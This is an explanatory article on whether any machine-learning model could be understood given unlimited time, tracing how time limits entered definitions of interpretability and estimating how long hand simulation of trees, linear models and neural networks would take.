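# Can any machine-learning model be understood given enough time? The time limit in definitions of interpretability

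## What does it mean to say that any model can be understood given enough time?

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand a model that a computer has produced from data. Researchers have not agreed on a definition, but several definitions include a time limit. Under these, a model is interpretable only if a given person can understand it within some stated or reasonable time. The usual argument for the limit is that a person with unlimited time could understand any model, so without a limit every model would count as interpretable. The claim that a person could understand any model given unlimited time may or may not be true. The limit also affects the practical choice between a model small enough to read and a larger one with a shorter explanation attached.

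### Models and explanations

A model, in this sense, is a function. It takes an input, such as the details of a loan application, and returns a prediction, such as whether the applicant will repay. A learning algorithm produces the function from records of past cases by setting the model's parameters, the numbers (or, in some kinds of model, the tests and cut-off values) that fix which output goes with which input. A bank with a few thousand old loans on file might get a decision tree from such an algorithm. A decision tree is a series of tests in which each result leads either to another test or to a verdict. An invented one with three tests could look like this:

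- Has the applicant missed a debt payment in the past two years?
  - If no: would repayments take more than 30 per cent of the applicant's income? If yes, refuse. If no, approve.
  - If yes: has somebody agreed to guarantee the loan? If yes, approve. If no, refuse.

For the same application, a linear model would multiply each input by a fixed weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. A missed payment might subtract 25 points and a guarantor add 20. Honegger (2018) points out in *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* that such a model contains no interactions between inputs unless somebody adds them by hand. Without them, everyone with a guarantor gets the 20 points, whereas in the tree a guarantor helps only applicants who have missed a payment.

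A neural network computes weighted sums in layers. Each layer's sums pass through a simple bent or curved function and become the inputs of the next layer. After a few layers, the effect of changing one input depends on the values of the others. Small networks have a few dozen parameters, and the largest have many billions. Another common way to improve accuracy is to combine models in an ensemble, such as several hundred trees that each cast a vote. Rüping (2006), in *Learning Interpretable Models*, explains that ensembles are hard to read even when each tree is small, because the reader has to understand every component and the rule that combines them. The reader also cannot safely interpret one component alone, since it may only be there to correct the others.

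A model's simplicity depends more on its size than on its family. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) says a person should be able to work through a model's calculations in "reasonable" time, and notes that a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Shallow trees and linear models with few inputs are the standard examples of models that a person can understand as a whole, though *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* (2023) adds that the person also needs the relevant technical and domain knowledge. Honegger suggests that someone of normal cognition can understand a tree with two levels of tests and four outcomes, which is the shape of the loan tree.

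People build complex models because they often predict better. Simple models are typically somewhat less accurate, according to *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025), particularly where the relationships in the data are highly nonlinear or involve many variables. The difference in accuracy varies a good deal, and in Rüping's experiments a large cut in complexity often reduced performance only slightly.

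A bank that wants the accurate complex model can still add a post-hoc explanation, which is a separate, shorter account made after training. The explanation might list the inputs that most affected one refusal, or it might be a small tree fitted to imitate the large model's decisions. Honegger gives the example of house prices. Price may not rise in a straight line with floor area across the whole market, but a straight line may fit well enough for houses between 190 and 210 square metres, and a simple explanation can use it there. If the range is widened to between 150 and 250, the line probably stops fitting.

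A post-hoc explanation is separate from the model and has its own length and its own errors. Its fidelity is the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the model. If a small tree agrees with the bank's neural network on 92 applications out of 100, its fidelity is 92 per cent, and for the other eight applicants it explains a decision that the network did not make. *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (2024) uses "interpretability" for a person's ability to follow a model's decision process without external aids, and "explainability" for useful insight into decisions whose exact logic is too complex to trace. Many authors use the words interchangeably, which is one reason statements about how long "understanding" takes are hard to compare.

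### Three grades of understanding

The word "understand" is the other source of trouble. Suppose an applicant has a clean payment record and a guarantor, and wants a loan whose repayments would take 35 per cent of her income.

Simulation means working out the model's output for her by hand, step by step. A clerk looks up her payment record and checks it against the first test, then looks up the 35 per cent, compares it with the limit of 30, and refuses the loan. The two lookups and two comparisons make four elementary steps, which take twenty seconds at an assumed five seconds each.

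Behavioural prediction means saying correctly how the output would change if the input changed, without recomputing everything. For example, one could predict that the bank would still refuse her if the guarantor withdrew, because the model doesn't consider guarantors for people with clean records. Smaller instalments over a longer period would help once repayments fell to 30 per cent of her income. Surprisingly, a missed payment would also help, because it would move her to the other branch of the tree, where her guarantor would get her the loan.

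Grasp of the reasons means knowing why the model gives its outputs, in terms short enough to hold in mind. For the loan tree, it is enough to know that a borrower with a clean record must be able to afford the loan, and that a borrower with a missed payment must have someone else who will pay. This summary also shows that a worse record can turn a refusal into an approval because the branch for missed payments doesn't test affordability. The bank may or may not have wanted this. A clerk could simulate the tree for years without a mistake and never notice the effect.

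Some evidence suggests that people treat simulation and behavioural prediction as different tasks. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), users spent much less time on "what if" questions than on simulation, whether the model was a decision tree, a logistic regression (a close relative of the linear model) or a neural network. They probably reasoned from the relevant part of the model instead of running the whole model again. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) extends the point to complex algorithms. On its account, people need a mental model of the algorithm that they can form, hold and use with little effort, and this mental model need not reproduce every calculation.

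Published definitions use different grades of understanding, usually without making the choice explicit. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) discusses a definition on which one model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases. That is simulation, and by that standard the clerk who never noticed the oddity understands the loan tree perfectly. *Model Transparency and Interpretability* (2022), a survey written for the insurance industry, gives two other definitions. One is based on whether a person can understand the cause of a decision, which is close to grasping the reasons for it. The other is based on whether a person can consistently predict the model's result, and it doesn't specify whether the person may do so by working through the arithmetic.

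Reasons can also be local or global, as *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) uses those terms. Local interpretability concerns one decision, such as why the bank rejected a particular application (here, because 35 is more than 30). Global interpretability concerns the patterns in the whole model, which for the loan tree are the two clauses about affordability and guarantors. The local reason for a refusal would not have revealed the oddity.

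Rüping also distinguishes understanding a model from believing it and from knowing how it was produced. Everybody understands his example sentence, "rhinoceroses can fly", and can reason about what it would mean for aircraft safety, though hardly anybody believes it or can see how someone arrived at it. Similarly, a person may fully understand the loan tree while doubting that it predicts repayment and without knowing how the learning algorithm arrived at 30 per cent.

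The claim that a person can understand any model given enough time therefore has at least three versions. In the version about simulation, time seems to be the main constraint, since a larger model mostly means more steps of the same kind. The version about reasons also requires that there be a short account of why the model behaves as it does.

### How the claim entered the literature

The first text behind the claim is Rüping's doctoral dissertation at the University of Dortmund, which is more cautious than its later reputation suggests. Rüping regards interpretability as subjective and hard to formalise. He mentions that users differ in patience, among other things, and that some keep inspecting plots and properties of the data after others have given up. He thinks asking experts would be the most direct way to measure understanding, but experts are scarce, their time is expensive, and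 they may merely claim to have understood. He settles for a pragmatic definition that sets no time limit. Interpretability means using whatever type of model the user finds understandable, or minimising whatever measure of complexity the user chooses, such as the number of inputs.

He sets out three goals that are connected and sometimes compete: understandability, accuracy and efficiency. He includes accuracy because anyone can write down a trivial hypothesis that is easy to understand but has no connection to the data, such as a tree consisting of the single instruction "approve everyone". Time comes in under efficiency, where he asks "how much time the user is willing to invest" in making the learning algorithm's output more understandable. He then requires that the techniques for improving interpretability run fast enough for the user to inspect and adjust the model flexibly.

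Both remarks concern the work of *making* a model understandable, which an analyst does at a screen with help from software. Neither is quite about how long somebody needs to read the finished model. The concluding chapter confirms this reading. There Rüping asks that optimising interpretability not become a "performance bottleneck", and his example compares the computing time needed to choose a good subset of inputs in one pass with the time needed to search every subset. With *d* inputs there are 2^*d* subsets, so twenty inputs give about a million, and one of his data sets had 552 inputs. He comes closest to a limit on human time near the end, where he says that analysts should weigh accuracy and understandability together within the time available for the analysis.

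Rüping does not say in his statement of goals or his conclusions that unlimited time would make any model understandable. If anything, the psychology he relies on suggests the opposite. He cites George Miller's 1956 finding that people can deal with only about seven items at once, give or take two. He infers that when the best model for a task is very complex, people can reason about it only by abstracting, approximating or splitting the problem into independent parts. His own proposal does this by combining a readable global model with local models that correct it in small regions. Miller's limit applies to how much a person can hold in mind at one moment, so extra hours don't obviously raise it, though they do give people more time to abstract and split the problem.

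The infinite-time remark appears ten years later in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Models and Representations* (Bibal and Frénay, 2016), a six-page paper that tries to organize the field's vocabulary. The paper credits Rüping with dividing interpretability into accuracy, understandability and efficiency, but restates efficiency as the time available to the user to grasp the model. This is in effect a new criterion under the old name, because it no longer covers the speed of the software or the user's willingness to spend time improving the output. It covers only the time available for reading the model itself.

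In the next sentence, Bibal and Frénay justify the criterion by writing that, without it, one could argue that "any model could be understood given an infinite amount of time". They present this only as something a person could argue, and they cite no source for it. They offer no experiment or proof, give no figure for the time available, and go straight on to other authors' synonyms for interpretability. They do cite Rüping for the three-part scheme around the sentence, so a hurried reader could easily attribute the remark to him too.

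Honegger's 2018 master's thesis repeats the remark with two changes. The first is the word "almost" in the claim that, without the condition on time, "almost any model is interpretable". Honegger correctly credits the remark to Bibal and Frénay but does not say which models "almost" excludes. The second change is easier to miss and probably matters more. Honegger describes efficiency as the time a user needs to grasp the *explanation*, and credits that to Rüping, whose passage concerns the effort of improving a model's output and the speed of the tools. The shift is natural enough in a thesis about methods that explain individual predictions of complex models, but the time limit now applies to the explanation, while the infinite-time remark applies to the model. A user may read a five-line explanation of a neural network in half a minute and learn very little about whether anybody could understand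 the network itself, given any amount of time. Surveys have since repeated Honegger's wording, including "almost", with the same two credits.

### What the argument needs

The remark that any model can be understood given enough time is a reduction to absurdity, aimed at definitions of interpretability that set no time limit. Under such a definition, a model is interpretable if a given person can understand it in some amount of time, however long. If that is possible for every model, then every model is interpretable and the word excludes none of them. A bank that had promised its regulator an interpretable model could then use any model and keep its promise.

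A definition with a time limit fixes one value *T* beforehand and requires U(*m*, *T*) to hold. Even if each model can be understood in some amount of time, there may be no single *T* that is enough for all of them. If *T* is ten minutes, the loan tree meets the definition and a network with a billion parameters presumably does not, even if someone with unlimited time could understand the network.

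The argument for a time limit depends less on this supposition than the wording of the remark implies. If a few strange models could never be understood, a definition without a limit would exclude those few and admit the rest, so it would still be nearly useless for choosing between models. Honegger's "almost" therefore does not weaken the argument. Even if a great many models could never be understood, a time limit would still be useful for excluding those that people could understand eventually, but far too late. For example, an ordinary network with a million parameters needs roughly a million multiplications for one prediction. A person doing one every five seconds, without sleep, would take about 58 days to work through a single loan application.

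The case for a time limit requires only that some models take longer to understand than their users have. The million-parameter network is already an example, if understanding a model means simulating it. The claim that any model can be understood given unlimited time is much stronger, and Bibal and Frénay's hedged sentence is not evidence for it. Their sentence is better read as a reason for including a time limit in definitions of interpretability.

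*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a paper about attempts to work out what goes on inside neural networks, proposes a conjecture called the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism". In its strong form, people could understand artificial intelligences built from neural networks with enough time, good and concise explanations, memory devices and other cognitive tools. Weaker forms claim this only for most network behaviour. The paper says the conjecture might fail because a network may use concepts that its human interpreters lack. If these concepts are numerous or important, interpretability may be severely limited. More time would then help only if people could use it to acquire the concepts.

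Other definitions set a limit based on what the user can do, without mentioning hours. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) requires that a model combine its concepts only in ways that the user can tractably reason about, and gives as a counterexample a rule with a thousand conditions joined by "and". The paper says such a rule may be perfectly well defined, "yet no human can meaningfully process it". Whether that is right depends on the grade of understanding. Checking a thousand conditions, with one look-up and one comparison for each, takes two thousand steps, or a little under three hours at five seconds a step. Some behavioural predictions are easier still. For example, if an applicant meets all thousand conditions, a person can predict that breaking any one of them will stop the rule from applying. But a person probably cannot say in a few words what the thousand conditions have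 in common, and if they have nothing in common, more time will not help.

The answer also depends on whether the person given unlimited time may use tools. The optimists' conjecture allows memory devices and other tools, but *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* counts a model as interpretable only if a person can follow it without external aids. Under that rule, someone simulating a million-parameter network would have to keep the intermediate sums in their head, and would lose track of them within minutes, however much time they had.

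## How do definitions of interpretability set a time limit?

Definitions of interpretability that include time differ on whose time counts, what the person has to do in it, and who decides how much is enough. Few give a figure in minutes or hours. An early version, the "human window", does not measure time. The artificial-intelligence researcher Donald Michie developed it in Edinburgh in the early 1980s, partly with the chess player Danny Kopec. On this view, people cannot understand a program that needs too much calculation at each step or too much memory.

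### The human window

Michie's main example is a chess ending, king and queen against king and rook. At a 1977 conference in Toronto, Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories presented a program that played it perfectly. Michie explains in *Human Window on the World* (1985) that Thompson had no complete set of rules for the ending, so he had the computer work backwards through all of the roughly four million possible positions, find the right move in each, and store it in a look-up table.

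The side with the queen can force a win from almost any starting position, and chess masters can usually do so against a human defender. In Toronto, two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, repeatedly failed to win against the table, according to a passage by Michie that van Emden and Vellino quote in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*. They then wanted to know the main ideas behind the defence. Thompson could not tell them, because the table contained only positions and moves.

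A programmer could also write a very small program for the same ending, containing only the rules of chess and an instruction to follow every line of play to the end, assuming that whatever is good for one side is bad for the other. A person can easily check that the program is correct, but nobody can carry it out by hand. If each side had ten moves to choose from at every turn, looking three moves ahead for both sides would produce a million lines of play. At five seconds a line, following them all would take 58 days without sleep. Most positions are much more than three moves from the end of the game, and van Emden and Vellino think that short-term memory would fail after a few layers of moves and replies anyway.

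The look-up table has the opposite problem. If someone printed it in order, like a telephone directory, a reader could find any position with at most 22 comparisons by repeatedly halving the part left to search. Each comparison also needs a look-up, and reading off the move needs one more, so the search takes at most 45 steps, or a little under four minutes. But the table gives no reason for the move, which may even look wrong to a chess master. Reading the whole table would take about 230 days at five seconds an entry, and the reader would probably understand the strategy no better than Berliner and Day did.

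Michie described the search program as intelligible to people but not executable by them, and the table as executable but not intelligible. Calling the search program intelligible seems a little generous. A person who understands it knows why its moves are good in general, since each is the best available against every reply, but could not have told Berliner and Day why the rook had gone to one square instead of another.

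Some programs store less than the table and calculate less than the full search. Van Emden and Vellino describe two ways of making them. A programmer can start from the table and replace all the positions that need the same move with a rule that recognises them by a few features. Or a chess expert can divide the ending into smaller games, each with its own goal, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board, so that the program only has to search as far as the next goal. A person can both understand and carry out some of these programs. Michie called this overlap the human window, and thought researchers would have to find out whether each task had one.

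The relevant abilities here are those of an expert supervising the program while it runs. Michie gave the example of the Dutch steel company Hoogovens, which in the 1970s put a computer in control of a mill that rolled hot steel slabs into sheet. Each set of rollers had to turn faster than the last, and mistakes caused very expensive stoppages. Human operators stayed on as supervisors who could override the computer. They could not understand what the line was doing under computer control, so at first they were tempted to intervene when the computer was doing better than they would have. After they learned to stand back, they failed to intervene when they should have. A few weeks with the program might have solved this, but the operators needed to understand it while the steel was moving.

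The human window does imply a time limit, set by the capacity of human memory and calculation, which nobody chooses, and by the speed of whatever the program controls. The speed of the computer is a separate matter. Michie (1982), in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, says that machine learning makes stored information more accurate, adds to it, or lets the machine deliver it faster or with fewer resources, and he treats intelligibility to the user as a further aim. Thompson's table delivered its information very quickly.

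### "Reasonable" time for a calculation

*Simulatability* is stricter and narrower than the human window. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* introduces it as transparency at the level of the whole model. A person should be able to contemplate the entire model at once and work through every calculation for a prediction in reasonable time. A model can meet one requirement and fail the other.

Decision trees show this best, because a tree can grow much faster than the path that one prediction follows through it. The loan tree has three tests on two levels, and a clerk applies two of them to any one application. Each further level adds one test to the path and roughly doubles the number of tests in the tree. A full tree with twenty levels has about a million tests, but the clerk still applies only twenty of them to one application. That takes forty steps, or three minutes and twenty seconds.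 Just reading every test in the tree once, at five seconds each, would take about 61 days.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* therefore suggests two kinds of simulatability, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the computation for a single prediction. The twenty-level tree is far too large to meet the first, but a person can follow the computation for one prediction. Thompson's directory is an extreme example of the same gap. For a linear model, the two kinds are nearly the same, because every prediction uses every weight.

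The user's task determines which kind matters. An applicant who wants to check her refusal needs only the path her application took. A regulator who wants to know whether the bank ever treats a worse payment record as an advantage may have to look at the whole tree.

The paper concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that human cognition is limited enough to confine the ambiguity to "several orders of magnitude". That is still a wide range. Suppose the shortest limit anybody would propose is one minute, or twelve steps. That is enough for a linear model with four inputs: four look-ups, four multiplications, three additions and a comparison with the threshold. Three orders of magnitude more is a thousand minutes, or nearly seventeen hours, enough for a linear model with four thousand inputs. Few people would call both models interpretable. But even the longer limit excludes an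 ordinary million-parameter network, which needs 58 days, so some cases can be settled without defining "reasonable".

The paper refers only to "a human" and doesn't say who would set the time limit. It defines the task more precisely than the human window does, because the person has to do every calculation, without shortcuts and presumably without mistakes.

### The time a user can afford

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* starts instead from the user's situation. It lists time constraints, meaning how long the user can spend understanding the explanation, among the factors that may determine what kind of explanation a task needs. Somebody making a decision at a patient's bedside, or while running an industrial plant, must understand the explanation quickly. Somebody checking a model for discrimination may be willing to spend hours, and a scientist looking for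 the main features of a large biological data set may have days.

That paper describes a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns, and a score in each cell for how well the method worked on the task. An algorithm could then look for a small number of hidden factors that account for the scores, and the paper hypothesizes that time constraints are one of them. If that is right, preventing medical errors at the bedside and spotting abusive posts on social media might need similar explanations, since both involve a quick decision about one case. Filling in such a table would be expensive, so the paper suggests first testing its hypotheses about the factors in cheaper experiments with simplified tasks.

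It describes several tasks researchers could use for this. In forward simulation, a person sees an explanation and an input and has to say what the model's output will be. In counterfactual simulation, which is behavioural prediction in reverse, the person also sees the output and has to say what would need to change for the model to give a different one. For the loan applicant whose repayments would take 35 per cent of her income, a correct answer is "get the repayments down to 30 per cent". These tests are meant to apply whether the explanation is the model itself or a post-hoc one, so the paper's "time to understand the explanation" can cover either.

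The user's expertise is another factor on the list, and it affects how much time the user needs. Experts group information into larger units called "chunks". A clinician may think of autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder together as developmental conditions, while someone else sees two unrelated names. The clinician may therefore read an explanation that mentions a dozen diagnoses faster than the hospital's ethicist does, so a limit of five minutes means little unless it specifies the user.

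*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) adopts the idea as "time limitation", the time that the user has available or "is allowed to spend" on understanding an explanation. The phrase "is allowed to spend" implies that an employer or a regulator may set the limit instead of the user. The survey gives two examples. In an imminent disaster, a simple explanation is better, but in a loan procedure, where time is not a constraint, the user may prefer a longer and more exhaustive explanation.

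The loan example depends on who the user is. A clerk who handles forty applications in an eight-hour day has twelve minutes for each. An auditor who examines the same model once a year may have weeks. The model could then be interpretable for the auditor but not for the clerk, even if they were equally able and asked the same question.

Both papers use time mainly to choose between explanations, and neither offers it as a test that a model passes or fails. The argument that a definition without a time limit would admit every model does treat time as such a test. A hospital could accept that bedside explanations should be short without deciding whether a long one would count as interpretable.

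Guidotti and colleagues also report that none of the works they reviewed included real experiments on how long people need to understand an explanation. Some used the explanation's size as a stand-in, such as the depth of a tree or the number of rules. This can go badly wrong, since the twenty-level tree would take two months to understand based on its number of tests but three minutes based on its depth. Their remark covers only the methods in their survey, however. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* cites a study by Piltaver and colleagues (2016) that had already measured how response times change with a decision tree's structure, for tasks that included classifying a case and explaining a classification.

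Time constraints remained a minor subject. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (Saeed and Omlin, 2021) lists the challenges raised in 58 papers, most of them surveys. Twenty-three called for more formal definitions and measures. Two mentioned time constraints, and neither had been peer-reviewed.

### Study time as something to measure

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) do without a limit and measure how long people study a program. They work with concepts that a learning algorithm has written out as logical definitions, and define two quantities for a group of people. *Comprehensibility* is the average accuracy with which the group applies the definition to new cases after studying it. *Inspection time* is the average time they spend on studying it. If *n* people study a definition for times *t*₁ to *t*ₙ and then score *c*₁ to *c*ₙ on new cases, the two quantities are

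comprehensibility = (*c*₁ + … + *c*ₙ) / *n*

inspection time = (*t*₁ + … + *t*ₙ) / *n*

Their experiment tested whether participants could use what they had learned to solve new problems. According to *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, it also tested whether participants could give the definitions meaningful names, and whether the names helped them apply the definitions. Related measurements included how often people recognised what a definition meant and how long they took to think of a suitable name.

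The naming test comes close to measuring a grasp of the reasons. Suppose a definition says that X is related to Y if X is the parent of somebody who is a parent of Y. A patient reader can apply it correctly to any family tree without noticing that it means "grandparent". A reader who does notice can use everything they know about grandparents, and will probably answer faster too. The accuracy score alone would not distinguish a reader who inspects the definition for a long time and then names it correctly from one who also takes a long time but then applies it correctly and mechanically.

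If time and accuracy are measured separately, nobody needs to decide in advance what is reasonable, but the two measures do not always show which model is better. Suppose people get 90 per cent of new cases right after studying one definition for five minutes, and 80 per cent right after studying another for one minute. The first definition is more comprehensible, but the second is quicker to inspect. Choosing between them depends on how much the user values the extra four minutes. Averages can also hide differences between people. A score of 80 per cent might mean that everybody got 80, or that half the group got everything right and the other half got 60.

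The average study time may also be longer or shorter than people needed, because some give up early and others keep reading after they have understood. Inspection time therefore depends at least partly on the participants, who differ in patience, as Rüping remarked.

*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* bases its definition of comprehensibility on this work, but keeps only how accurately people apply a model and drops how long they take. Oddly, a model that people apply perfectly in a week then counts as more comprehensible than one they apply in a minute with an occasional mistake.

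Ai and colleagues (2021) proposed a "cognitive window" for explanations that machines produce, and also found that explanations outside it can make people perform worse. This is more troubling than the case of the chess table in Michie's account, which left Berliner and Day without an explanation but did not make them worse at chess. A definition of interpretability therefore has to compare how well people do with and without the explanation. If people choose the right move 75 per cent of the time without help and 65 per cent of the time after studying an explanation, the explanation would still meet a definition that required only 60 per cent.

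Dhurandhar and colleagues (2017) include the comparison in their definition. They call a model δ-interpretable, relative to a target (usually a person), if information from the model improves the target's performance by a factor of δ. The harmful explanation would fail that test however small the required improvement. Their definition sets no limit on how long the improvement may take.

### Person, task, time and accuracy

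All these proposals can be compared by writing them in one form:

> A model *M* is interpretable for a person *P*, a question *Q*, a time limit *T* and an accuracy *a* if *P* answers *Q* about *M* within *T* with accuracy at least *a*.

For the loan tree, *P* might be a new clerk and *Q* the task of giving the bank's decision on applications the clerk has not seen. If *T* is one minute per application and *a* is 95 per cent, the tree should pass easily, since working through it takes twenty seconds. If *Q* is instead the task of finding which changes would turn a refusal into an approval, the clerk has to notice that a missed payment would help, and a minute may not be enough.

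The table shows how far each proposal fills in the four variables.

| Proposal | Person *P* | Task *Q* | Time *T* | Accuracy *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human window (van Emden and Vellino on Michie) | An expert supervisor | Follow the program and be able to carry it out | No figure; depends on human capacity and the process under control | Not stated |
| Simulatability (*The Mythos of Model Interpretability*) | "A human" | Step through every calculation for a prediction | "Reasonable" | Presumably no mistakes |
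| Efficiency (Bibal and Frénay) | The user | Grasp the model | The time available to the user | Not stated |
| Time constraints (*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*) | The user, whose expertise matters | Varies with the application | What the user can afford, from moments to days | Not stated |
| Time limitation (Guidotti and colleagues) | The user | Understand an explanation | What the user has or is allowed | Not stated |
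| Comprehensibility and inspection time (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues) | A group of people | Apply a definition to new cases | An average, with no limit | An average, with no threshold |
| Comprehensibility (*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*) | A human user | Apply the model to new cases | Not stated | Higher than for the rival model |

None of them sets all four. The proposals with the most detail about time have the least about accuracy, and the ones that measure accuracy either don't fix the time or leave it out. This matters because a person can nearly always work faster by accepting more mistakes, so a ten-minute limit doesn't rule out any model if the person is allowed to guess.

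If a bank's model approves 80 per cent of applications, someone who has never seen the model can match 80 per cent of its decisions by always answering "approve". The accuracy *a* therefore has to be well above what the person could achieve without the model, as the results on harmful explanations also suggest.

The choice of questions matters as much as the score. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* draws the test cases at random from the task. This suits a clerk who will handle ordinary applications, but it gives little weight to rare cases. If two questions in a hundred depended on the unusual effect of a missed payment, a clerk who never noticed the effect could still score 98 per cent. An auditor looking for that kind of fault would need different questions.

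*T* also has to include both reading the model and working out the answer. If it covered only the reading, Thompson's directory would be interpretable with no study, because a person can start looking up positions immediately. If it covered only the answering, somebody who had spent ten years learning a network by heart would count as understanding it in seconds. If the same person will answer many questions, the reading time can be spread over them. An hour of study is a lot for one loan application, but spread over a hundred applications it adds only 36 seconds to each.

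The computer's time is separate from the user's, but "efficiency" is used for both. Bibal and Frénay use it for the time a user needs to grasp a model. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on how to evaluate explanations, uses it for the computing resources needed to produce an explanation. The review sorts evaluation measures into 41 groups, and execution time is the only group under efficiency. It classes efficiency as a technical property and puts brevity, the closest measure to time saved for the reader, under interpretability as "parsimony". The review covers only measures that need no human participants, so it could hardly have included reading time. Still, "efficiency" in recent work often refers to computing time rather than the time people need.

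A program may take an hour to produce an explanation that a doctor reads in ten seconds, or a second to produce one that takes her an hour to read. At the bedside, both times count toward her time limit because she has to wait for the program and then read. For an auditor who can leave the program running overnight, only the reading time matters.

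## Would unlimited time be enough to understand any model?

If understanding a model means simulating it, then it is almost trivially true that any model can be understood given unlimited time. A trained model is a finite list of parameters with fixed instructions for combining them with an input. Each instruction is a step a schoolchild could do, such as multiplying two numbers or checking which is larger. Alan Turing modeled his 1936 definition of computation on a clerk following rules with pencil and paper. A clerk with enough paper and time can therefore carry out any computation a computer can, including running a neural network.

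### The calculation by hand

At five seconds a step, the time ranges from seconds to millennia.

| Calculation | Steps | Time without a break |
|---|---|---|
| One path of three tests through a decision tree | 3 | 15 seconds |
| A linear score on ten features (inputs) | 21 | 105 seconds |
| One prediction from a network with a million parameters | about 2 million | about 116 days |
| One token from a language model with 7 billion parameters | about 14 billion | about 2,200 years |

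The linear score takes ten multiplications, ten additions (one of them for a constant that such models usually include) and a comparison with the threshold. The times in the first two rows apply when the applicant's details are already written out beside the model. If the clerk had to look up each detail, the times would rise to 30 and 155 seconds. The million-parameter network takes twice the 58 days needed for its multiplications alone, because the clerk also has to add each product to a running total.

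The last row is for a large language model, a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Seven billion parameters is small for such a model today. Each token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which would take the clerk 70 billion seconds. A reply of 200 tokens would take about 440,000 years. These models usually choose each token partly at random, which the clerk can do with dice.

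More time also helps with mistakes. If the clerk gets one step in ten thousand wrong, a single token will involve about 1.4 million mistakes. If the clerk instead does every step twice and redoes it whenever the results differ, a mistake survives only when both attempts go wrong in the same way. That should happen at most about 140 times if the mistakes are independent. With a third attempt at every step, the calculation takes about 6,600 years and the expected number of mistakes falls to about 0.014, so the whole calculation is very probably right.

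So the claim holds for simulation if the person can keep written notes. Without notes, it fails for any model much bigger than the loan tree, however much time the person has.

### Checking every step without seeing why

Suppose a clerk has to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100. Adding them one at a time takes 99 additions, or a little over eight minutes, and gives 5,050. The clerk can check every addition and still not understand why the total is 5,050.

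A famous shortcut for adding the numbers from 1 to 100 is described in *The Crucial Role of Proof* (Womack, 1993) as a theorem of the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss. If the numbers from 1 to 50 are written in a row, with the numbers from 100 down to 51 underneath, each of the fifty columns adds up to 101, so the total is 50 × 101, or 5,050. This reason is short enough to hold in mind, and it also answers new questions. For example, the numbers from 1 to 200 make a hundred columns of 201, or 20,100. The clerk who had only done the additions would need another hundred of them to get that total.

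A curious clerk with time to spare might have noticed the columns. But the clerk could do the additions correctly without noticing them, and repeating the additions wouldn't make noticing them much more likely. If understanding a model means grasping the reasons for its outputs, the claim that unlimited time is enough depends on whether such a shortcut always exists and whether a person could always find it.

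Philosophers of science have discussed a similar gap in computer simulations of systems such as the climate. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process "epistemically opaque" to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

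More time can remove the first kind of opacity. If the relevant elements are the calculations behind one prediction, a million-parameter network that is opaque to a clerk today may no longer be opaque in 116 days. Whether more time can remove the second kind depends on what counts as part of a person's nature. If that includes dying after a century at most, a calculation that takes 2,200 years is essentially opaque, but that limit doesn't apply to a claim about unlimited time. Humphreys says that no person or group can "in practice" reproduce or understand most such computations, and he wants philosophers to pay more attention to what is possible in practice than in principle, so he is not really arguing against the claim.

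His definition also leaves unclear which elements are relevant, as Beisbart (2021) points out in *Opacity thought through*. One could treat a whole run of a climate program as a single element that solves some equations, or treat every addition as an element. If the elements are large, they are few, and scientists can know something about each. If they are tiny, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one matters. Beisbart discusses a proposal by Durán and Formanek (2018) that avoids this problem. They call a process opaque if a person cannot survey all the steps of its justification. Beisbart takes surveying to mean checking the process's correctness by hand. On that reading, unlimited time would remove the opacity, since a person could then check any finite calculation.

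Beisbart thinks this definition is too narrow, and gives the example of a "super-scientist" called Susan, who knows every relevant detail of the calculations in a run and has checked them all. She knows that a certain variable rose above 1 at one step, and that at the step before it was above 0.8 and two other variables were each above 0.1. She may still not realise that the earlier values are the reason for the later one, or be able to say what would have happened if one of the calculations had gone differently. Beisbart therefore defines opacity as the difficulty of knowing and understanding why an outcome arises.

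The example is convincing about reasons but less so about behavioural prediction, because Susan, with unlimited time, can change the input and redo the calculation. Beisbart considers a version of this reply, using the example of a British climate model that predicted a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Scientists cannot easily infer what the figure would have been under different assumptions about clouds, but they can change the program and run it again. Beisbart answers that extra runs take a lot of computing time, and that scientists mostly learn rough tendencies from many runs, such as that more of one thing brings more of another. The first answer doesn't apply to Susan if her time is unlimited, and the second matters less because she can calculate the exact result for any case she chooses.

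Susan could even work out every answer beforehand. A linear score on ten yes-or-no features has 1,024 possible applicants, and a complete table of results takes about 30 hours. With thirty features it takes more than 10,000 years, since each extra feature doubles the number of applicants. With the finished table, she can answer any question about how changing the input would change the output without recomputing anything. In this literal sense, the claim also holds for predicting the behaviour of any model with a finite number of possible inputs.

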